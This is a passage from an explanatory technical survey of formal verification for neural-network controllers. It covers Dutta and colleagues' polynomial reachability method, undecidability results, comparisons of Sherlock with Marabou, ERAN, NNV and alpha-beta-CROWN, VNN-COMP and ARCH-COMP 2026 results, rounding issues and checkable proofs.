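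The algorithm Dutta and colleagues published does not check the steps skipped by each jump, and all seven of their stability runs jumped between 2 and 16 steps at a time. As described, those runs prove that the system keeps returning to the target region, but not that it never leaves. Adding the check should be feasible, because computing the reachable states at each skipped step involves fewer copies of the control loop than the jump already computed. Researchers are still working on proofs without a time limit. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025), for example, studies regions where some allowed command can always keep a neural network model of the plant inside the region.

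### From a range to a polynomial

A trained plant model advances in discrete steps, so a proof about it does not cover the time between steps. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) uses differential equations, which describe the plant at every moment. They give the state's rate of change as a function of the state, the command and a disturbance. The controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its command constant in between.

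Chen and Sankaranarayanan had already helped develop Flow*, a tool that computes reachable sets for differential equations. Using Sherlock to compute the range of commands and passing that range to Flow* failed on every benchmark, because the range doesn't record which command goes with which state.

If a controller commands u = −x and the plant's next state is x + 0.5u, each state is half the previous one, so the system settles toward zero. When x lies between −1 and 1, u does too. A verifier that has only these two ranges must allow for the impossible case of x = 1 with u = 1, so it computes a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. Its computed range grows by half at every step, even though the actual states approach zero.

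Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan keep the link by replacing the network with a Taylor model, a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. If the model for this controller is −x ± 0.01, the next state is 0.5x ± 0.005, and the computed set shrinks almost as fast as the true one. At each control step, the method works as follows:

1. Flow* supplies the reachable set at the moment when the controller reads the state.
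2. The program samples states from this set, runs the network on them and fits a polynomial to its outputs by regression. The polynomial had degree two in all ten main benchmarks.
3. The program bounds the largest difference between polynomial and network anywhere in the set.
4. Flow* takes the polynomial plus this error as the command and follows the differential equations until the next reading. The sets it returns cover the whole interval, not only its end.

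Step 3 is the hard one because comparing a network directly with a curved polynomial gives a mixed-integer nonlinear problem, which is too large for existing solvers even when the network is tiny. The team therefore approximates the polynomial with linear pieces. Starting from a sample point, the program grows a box for as long as interval arithmetic confirms that the linear piece stays within a set tolerance of the polynomial, and repeats this until the boxes cover the set. A MILP can then encode both the network and the linear pieces, and Sherlock's method of alternating local search with solver calls bounds the gap between them. The total error is this gap plus the tolerance of the linear pieces. A poor regression widens the error interval, but the result stays sound.

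### Results on the benchmarks

The team's main example is TORA, the cart on a spring from the previous section, where a motor turns a mass to steady the cart. It has four state variables, and its 300-neuron controller acts once per time unit. From a starting box 0.01 wide in each variable, the range-only analysis failed after two control steps, while the polynomial method completed all 20. The polynomial method also completed all 20 from a box ten times as wide.

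Across ten benchmarks with two to four state variables, the horizons ran from 5 to 20 time units and the computations took from 6.5 to 1,081 seconds on a laptop. Five of them show where the time went:

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons | Horizon (time units) | Widest side of starting box | Run time | Share spent on the network error | Share spent in Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
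| 1 | 2 | 56 | 6 | 0.4 | 6.5 s | 14% | 81% |
| 7 | 3 | 500 | 10 | 0.1 | 57.4 s | 93% | 5% |
| 8 | 4 | 106 | 5 | 0.1 | 13.1 s | 13% | 75% |
| 9 (TORA) | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.1 | 36.7 s | 80% | 16% |
| 10 (car) | 4 | 500 | 10 | 0.05 | 1,081 s | 1% | 98% |

The car's controller has as many neurons as the one in benchmark 7, but almost all of the run time for the car was spent on the differential equations, so a faster network verifier would hardly have helped.

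The stated goal was to prove that every state variable stays between −2 and 2. For the car benchmark, the team computed a reachable set but could not have proved this property, because the car's first variable starts at 9.5.

The largest example is a quadrotor drone with 17 state variables, followed for 10 time units. Nine of the variables start in intervals 0.01 wide, and the other eight, including the drone's orientation, start at exact values. The network's command enters only the equation for velocity along the drone's vertical axis, and the equations for rotation contain their own restoring terms. The example shows that the method can handle 17 coupled variables, but not that it can verify a network in full control of a drone from a realistic range of starting states.

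### What the proof assumes about the plant

These proofs depend on several assumptions about the machine and its surroundings:

- The differential equations are exact, including constants such as masses.
- The disturbance stays within its stated range. In the ten benchmarks this was at most 0.01 in either direction.
- The controller receives the true state, with no sensor error.
- The network computes its command instantly and exactly on schedule.

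The controller's input doesn't pass through a perception network, so the proof doesn't cover camera errors like the one in the lane-keeping example unless someone bounds them separately and the verifier includes that bound. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* likewise concludes that real safety-critical systems will need realistic models of measurement and perception.

Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe two limits of their method. Over a large starting set, a low-degree polynomial fits the network badly, and a high-degree one takes a lot of computation. The method may also fail to control the error when trajectories move apart before they come together, as they do in the drone example. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes helps in both cases, but the number of boxes grows quickly. Covering starting intervals 0.1 wide in the drone's nine uncertain variables with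 boxes 0.01 wide would take a billion boxes.

### Why a failed proof does not show danger

Better algorithms can reduce these errors, but no algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a loop with a ReLU controller ever reaches a given set of states. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that this problem is undecidable, even with a single starting state and a plant whose next state is the command.

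Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops. Schilling and Zimmermann built a network that takes the line number and the two counters as input and outputs their values after the next instruction. Feeding the output back as input runs the program. The loop reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program stops, so no algorithm can decide reachability for all such loops.

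The construction needs an unlimited number of steps. If the number of steps is fixed and the plant is a ReLU network, the question becomes a finite MILP, which a solver can settle in principle. But *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that for plants governed by nonlinear differential equations, safety is undecidable even over a bounded time, whatever the controller.

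A sound method must therefore fail to prove some safe loops safe, and an unsafe state in a computed set may be one the loop never reaches. In *Demo Abstract*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2019) use gradient-based search with random restarts to look for an actual trajectory that breaks the requirement. If they find one, they add it to the training data and retrain the controller, but failing to find one does not settle whether the loop is safe.

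## How Dutta's methods compare with Marabou, ERAN, NNV and alpha-beta-CROWN

Other groups have built tools for the same problems as Sherlock, and all of these tools have to handle unstable neurons, which are on for some of the allowed inputs and off for others. Neurons that stay on or stay off are linear and easy to handle, but k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations. The tools differ mainly in how they avoid checking every combination. Sherlock relies on a MILP solver for this and uses local search to give the solver a good starting point.

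### Reluplex and Marabou: simplex with case splits

Reluplex takes a network, linear limits on its inputs and a linear description of the unwanted outputs. It then determines whether any allowed input produces such an output. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints:

1. Treat each neuron's sum a and output z as two separate variables, and ignore for now that z must equal max(a, 0).
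2. Use simplex to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If there are none, this case contains no violation.
3. If some neuron's a and z don't match, change one of them and return to step 2. If they all match, the values describe a real violation.
4. If the same neuron keeps needing repair, split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off.

In the earlier example, F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 2, one split is enough to decide whether F can reach 2.05. If x is positive or zero, F equals x and is at most 2. If x is negative or zero, F equals −x and is at most 1. F therefore cannot reach 2.05, a limit that Sherlock left undecided with δ = 0.1. Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but a user who wants a range has to narrow it down by testing a series of limits.

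Marabou, released in 2019 as the successor to Reluplex, keeps this basic method. Before it splits, it computes bounds on every neuron, which often show that a neuron is stable and needs no split. It can also divide a hard problem among many processor cores. Sherlock beat Reluplex in the 2018 timings, but Reluplex was a prototype without these additions, so those timings are of little use for comparing Sherlock with Marabou today.

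Neither tool handles differential equations. An engineer can use Marabou on a closed loop only by chaining copies of the controller and a piecewise-linear plant model into one network, a construction Dutta used in 2018.

### ERAN and alpha-beta-CROWN: bound propagation

Bound propagation computes bounds layer by layer instead of solving one large optimisation problem. The simplest version uses intervals. In the example, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so F lies in [0, 3]. The true maximum is 2, but the upper bound is 3 because it combines the first neuron's output at x = 2 with the second's at x = −1.

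Linear bounds avoid some of this error by keeping each neuron's output tied to the input. Suppose an unstable neuron's sum a lies between l and u. Its output is then at most u(a − l)/(u − l), the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u. It is also at least αa, for any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN, the method underlying alpha-beta-CROWN, sets α to 1 by default if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. In the example this gives:

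- first neuron, with sum x between −1 and 2: x ≤ output ≤ (2x + 2)/3
- second neuron, with sum −x between −2 and 1: 0 ≤ output ≤ (2 − x)/3
- their total: x ≤ F(x) ≤ (x + 4)/3

For x between −1 and 2, F therefore lies in [−1, 2]. The upper bound is now exact, but the lower bound is worse than the one from plain intervals.

Tuning the slopes fixes this. With slopes α₁ and α₂, the lower bound on F is (α₁ − α₂)x, which is 0 everywhere if the slopes are equal. The tuned range is [0, 2], the exact answer. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to this tuning, which the tool does by gradient ascent. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search loosens the result but keeps it sound. Sherlock with δ = 0.1 returns a slightly wider range, [−0.1, 2.1], but its error stays within δ on every network it finishes, whereas bound propagation alone guarantees no such limit.

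Tuning alone does not give exact bounds for some functions. G(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has a maximum of 1 on the same interval, but the default slopes give an upper bound of 2, and the best slopes give 4/3. Branch and bound finds the exact maximum by splitting on the first neuron. For x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and G is 0. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron equals x and tuned slopes give a bound of exactly 1. Alpha-beta-CROWN processes many such branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and drops each one as soon as its bound proves the property. The "beta" refers to extra coefficients that account for the splits in the bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list a further option for smaller networks, a MILP like Sherlock's that uses tight neuron bounds from the tuned propagation.

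ERAN, from ETH Zurich, belongs to the same family. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on whole sets of values, each enclosed in a simple shape. One of its shapes, DeepPoly, stores a lower and an upper linear bound for each neuron and also gives [−1, 2] in the example. This analysis alone either proves a property or leaves it undecided. Adding a MILP solver makes ERAN complete for ReLU networks but also adds the solver's running time.

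### NNV: star sets

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, computes the set of outputs itself. It describes a set by a centre c, some direction vectors and a weight for each vector:

c + w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ, where the weights satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

NNV's term for this is a star set. A linear layer changes only the centre and the vectors, so it adds no error. The exact mode splits a star in two at an unstable neuron, so the number of stars can double each time. The approximate mode keeps one star and adds a weight for the neuron's output, bounded by the ReLU's lower edges and the straight line above them. Both modes give [0, 2] in the example. A star also records which inputs produce which outputs, so the exact mode can return every input that violates a property, while Marabou returns one.

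The entries on soundness and completeness in this table assume exact arithmetic:

| Tool | Input | Method | Answer | Sound? | Complete? | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | ReLU network, linear input limits, δ | Local search and MILP | Range within δ of the true one | Yes | Only up to δ | Yes, with a learned plant or Flow* |
| Reluplex, Marabou | Network, linear conditions on inputs and outputs | Simplex and case splits | Proof or violating input | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | Only as one chained network |
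| ERAN | Network, input region, property | Abstract interpretation, optional MILP | Proof or "unknown"; violating input with MILP | Yes | Only with MILP | No |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | Network, input region, property | Tuned linear bounds, branch and bound | Proof or violating input | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | Through CROWN-Reach |
| NNV | Network or closed loop, starting set, property | Star sets | Output set, proof or violating inputs | Yes, except its statistical mode | For ReLU networks in exact mode | Yes |

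NNV's statistical mode uses conformal prediction, which estimates an output range from samples. Ladner and colleagues note that this mode scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who receives a "verified" result from NNV therefore needs to know which mode produced it.

### What the 2026 competition measured

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that analyse neural networks in isolation. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 questions. Each benchmark counts equally towards its maximum score of 2,400.

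| Rank | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% of the questions and NNV 59%. The ranking does not include Sherlock, Marabou or ERAN, which did not take part. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for violations and then tries CROWN with default and tuned slopes, without any branching. It refuted nearly as many properties as the winner but proved only about a quarter as many. Running without a GPU may explain part of that gap.

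The benchmark networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier, was used in only 18 of the competition's verification queries. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each.

For alpha-beta-CROWN, as for Sherlock, a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. While preparing a benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen gave the tool 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images per network. It timed out on 14.3% of the images for one network when each pixel could change by up to 2/255, but on 1.3% for another network with the same architecture, trained for changes of up to 8/255.

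### Closed loops since 2019

The closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP is a category of ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" that doesn't rank its entrants. Manzanas Lopez, Dutta and colleagues wrote up the category's first edition, in which developers ran Sherlock, NNV and a third tool, Verisig, on five benchmarks using their own machines. Sherlock produced results for four. NNV handled cruise control and TORA, the cart on a spring, but ran out of memory on the three-variable plant and couldn't yet accept the steered car's two commands. Verisig did not support ReLUs and used retrained networks. No tool verified the full cart-pole task, in which the controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right at full force.

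Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover four newer tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. NNV, which *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* still lists among that year's five entrants, was absent, and so was Sherlock. Three of the 2019 tasks reappear in similar form:

| Task | State variables | Control steps | Sherlock, 2019 | CORA, 2026 | CROWN-Reach, 2026 | JuliaReach, 2026 |
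|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 6 | 50 | under 4 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, 20 s | 4 | 20 | 19.2 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 65.6 s |
| Steered car, 10 s | 4 | 50 | 329.3 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 12 | 50 | not in the 2019 set | 33.4 s | 3,466 s | undecided |

Only the steered car allows a fairly direct comparison, because the starting set, target and horizon are the same. The newer tools are 30 to 45 times as fast on it, though some of the speedup comes from better hardware. The other comparisons are less direct because Sherlock's cruise-control time covers only one-twentieth of the lead car's starting positions, and for TORA, Sherlock had to keep the state within a box half as wide as the one used in 2026.

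CROWN-Reach, from the group behind alpha-beta-CROWN, has the same structure as Dutta's 2019 method and also uses Flow* for the plant. It gets linear bounds on the network directly from propagation, whereas Dutta fitted a polynomial and used a MILP to bound its error. That MILP took most of the run time on TORA, so it was a natural part to replace. It took almost none on the steered car, so the speedup there must have come mostly from something else, such as faster hardware or a faster analysis of the plant.

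Two papers by a Stanford-led group develop the MILP approach instead. One of them, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025), bounds the plant's nonlinear equations between piecewise-linear surfaces and encodes them with the ReLU controller in one MILP. Its tool, OvertPoly, works in discrete time and took 12 seconds for cruise control, 562 for TORA and 3,941 for the steered car. CORA could not verify TORA or the steered car in the paper's discrete-time comparison, but it verified both within ten seconds in ARCH-COMP's continuous-time version, so a tool's failure can depend on how the problem is set up.

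In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) shorten the forward calculation by also working backwards from the end. For the steered car, they compute 47 steps forwards from the start and three backwards from the unsafe states, then check that the two results do not overlap. With retrained controllers, this took 260 to 409 seconds, compared with 1,158 to 2,928 seconds for the forward method alone. On TORA, the backward part took more time than it saved.

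### Neurons, state variables and time

These results show that a tool can scale well in one respect and badly in another. Sasaki and colleagues report that no ARCH-COMP controller has more than about 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, the same limits as in the 2019 report. Over those seven years, tools for isolated networks progressed to verifying image classifiers with millions of parameters, while closed-loop tools improved mainly in speed and in the plants they could handle.

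Adding neurons increases the work, but often by less than adding state variables does. When Akinwande and colleagues doubled the steered car's controller from 500 to 1,000 neurons, OvertPoly took 2.5 times as long. The forward method needed 5,823 to 7,223 seconds for ten steps of a rotating rigid body with six state variables, longer than it needed for 50 steps of the four-variable car. The two plants also have different equations, so dimension may not explain the whole difference. On the 12-variable quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach succeeded only with each uncertain starting interval shrunk to a hundredth of its width.

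Long horizons make even small plants hard to verify. The 2026 cart-pole has four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA verified it only after reducing each starting interval to 40% of its width. A spacecraft-docking task with four state variables and 40 steps remains unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear safety condition.

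Training can matter more than any of these. On a robot-navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds for a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points. Similarly, OvertPoly's time on TORA fell from 562 to 2 seconds when Akinwande and colleagues retrained the controller without changing its architecture. Engineers may therefore gain more by planning for verification before they train a network than by looking for a faster tool afterwards.

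### Does "sound" survive computer arithmetic?

A proof that an algorithm is sound usually assumes real numbers, but computers round. The 32-bit arithmetic that alpha-beta-CROWN can use keeps about seven significant digits, and each rounding can push a computed upper bound slightly below the true one. A program can prevent this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say that it remains sound under rounding when it runs on a CPU, and ERAN's developers designed its main shapes with the same aim, but this protection does not extend to an external MILP solver.

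MILP solvers also work with tolerances. By default, Gurobi, the solver inside Sherlock, treats a value as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of one. With M = 10,000, an error of that size in a neuron's on-off variable can make the neuron's output 0.1 too high, which equals δ in the example. This error enlarges the set of solutions, so it leads to false alarms. Rounding is dangerous when it makes the solver discard a branch that contains a real violation.

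The deployed network may also compute slightly different outputs from the analysed one. In 32-bit arithmetic, starting from 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A chip in a vehicle may add numbers in a different order from the analyst's computer, or store the weights with fewer digits. If the proved bound leaves enough margin, engineers can allow for these differences, but they must derive the allowance for the actual chip and software.

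Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that satisfied the conditions only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the organisers rerun each claimed counterexample with one fixed software version, and the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

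The competition's error counts are also an imperfect measure of soundness. They include missing or invalid counterexamples, which are false alarms and do not make a tool unsound. Agate, a new entrant, had 955 incorrect results, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. A false proof normally goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a count of zero is weak evidence of soundness. One benchmark addresses this by turning 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, so developers can check a tool's verdicts against those answers.

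### Proofs that a small program can check

Marabou can produce proofs that a much smaller, independent program checks, so a user doesn't have to trust the large verifier. A proof that F cannot reach 2.05 would contain the two cases from the split and a contradiction for each. In the first case, F equals x, so reaching 2.05 requires x ≥ 2.05, but the input limits require x ≤ 2. Combining the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.05, which is false. In the second case, F equals −x, and combining −x ≥ 2.05 with the input limit −x ≤ 1 gives 0 ≤ −1.05, which is also false.

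For a larger network, each contradiction combines many inequalities, and Marabou supplies the number by which to multiply each one. The checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers, adds them and confirms that the result is impossible. It also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. The checker can use exact fractions, so a rounding error in Marabou may make a proof fail the check but can't make a false proof pass. Gurobi supplies no comparable certificate for a MILP, so users of Sherlock have to trust Gurobi's final result that no such input exists.

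This matters to a certifier who would otherwise have to qualify the verifier itself. Vibecheck, second in the 2026 ranking, could be hard to qualify because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. With a checkable proof, the certifier would need to examine only the checker and the translation of the network and property into inequalities. The proof would still apply to the network in exact arithmetic, so it wouldn't cover differences in how the deployed chip computes the network.

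Checking each contradiction takes little computation, but a proof must store one for every final case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. The verifier also has to record how it derived each bound, which takes time and memory, and it can't use shortcuts that don't produce a certificate. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal.
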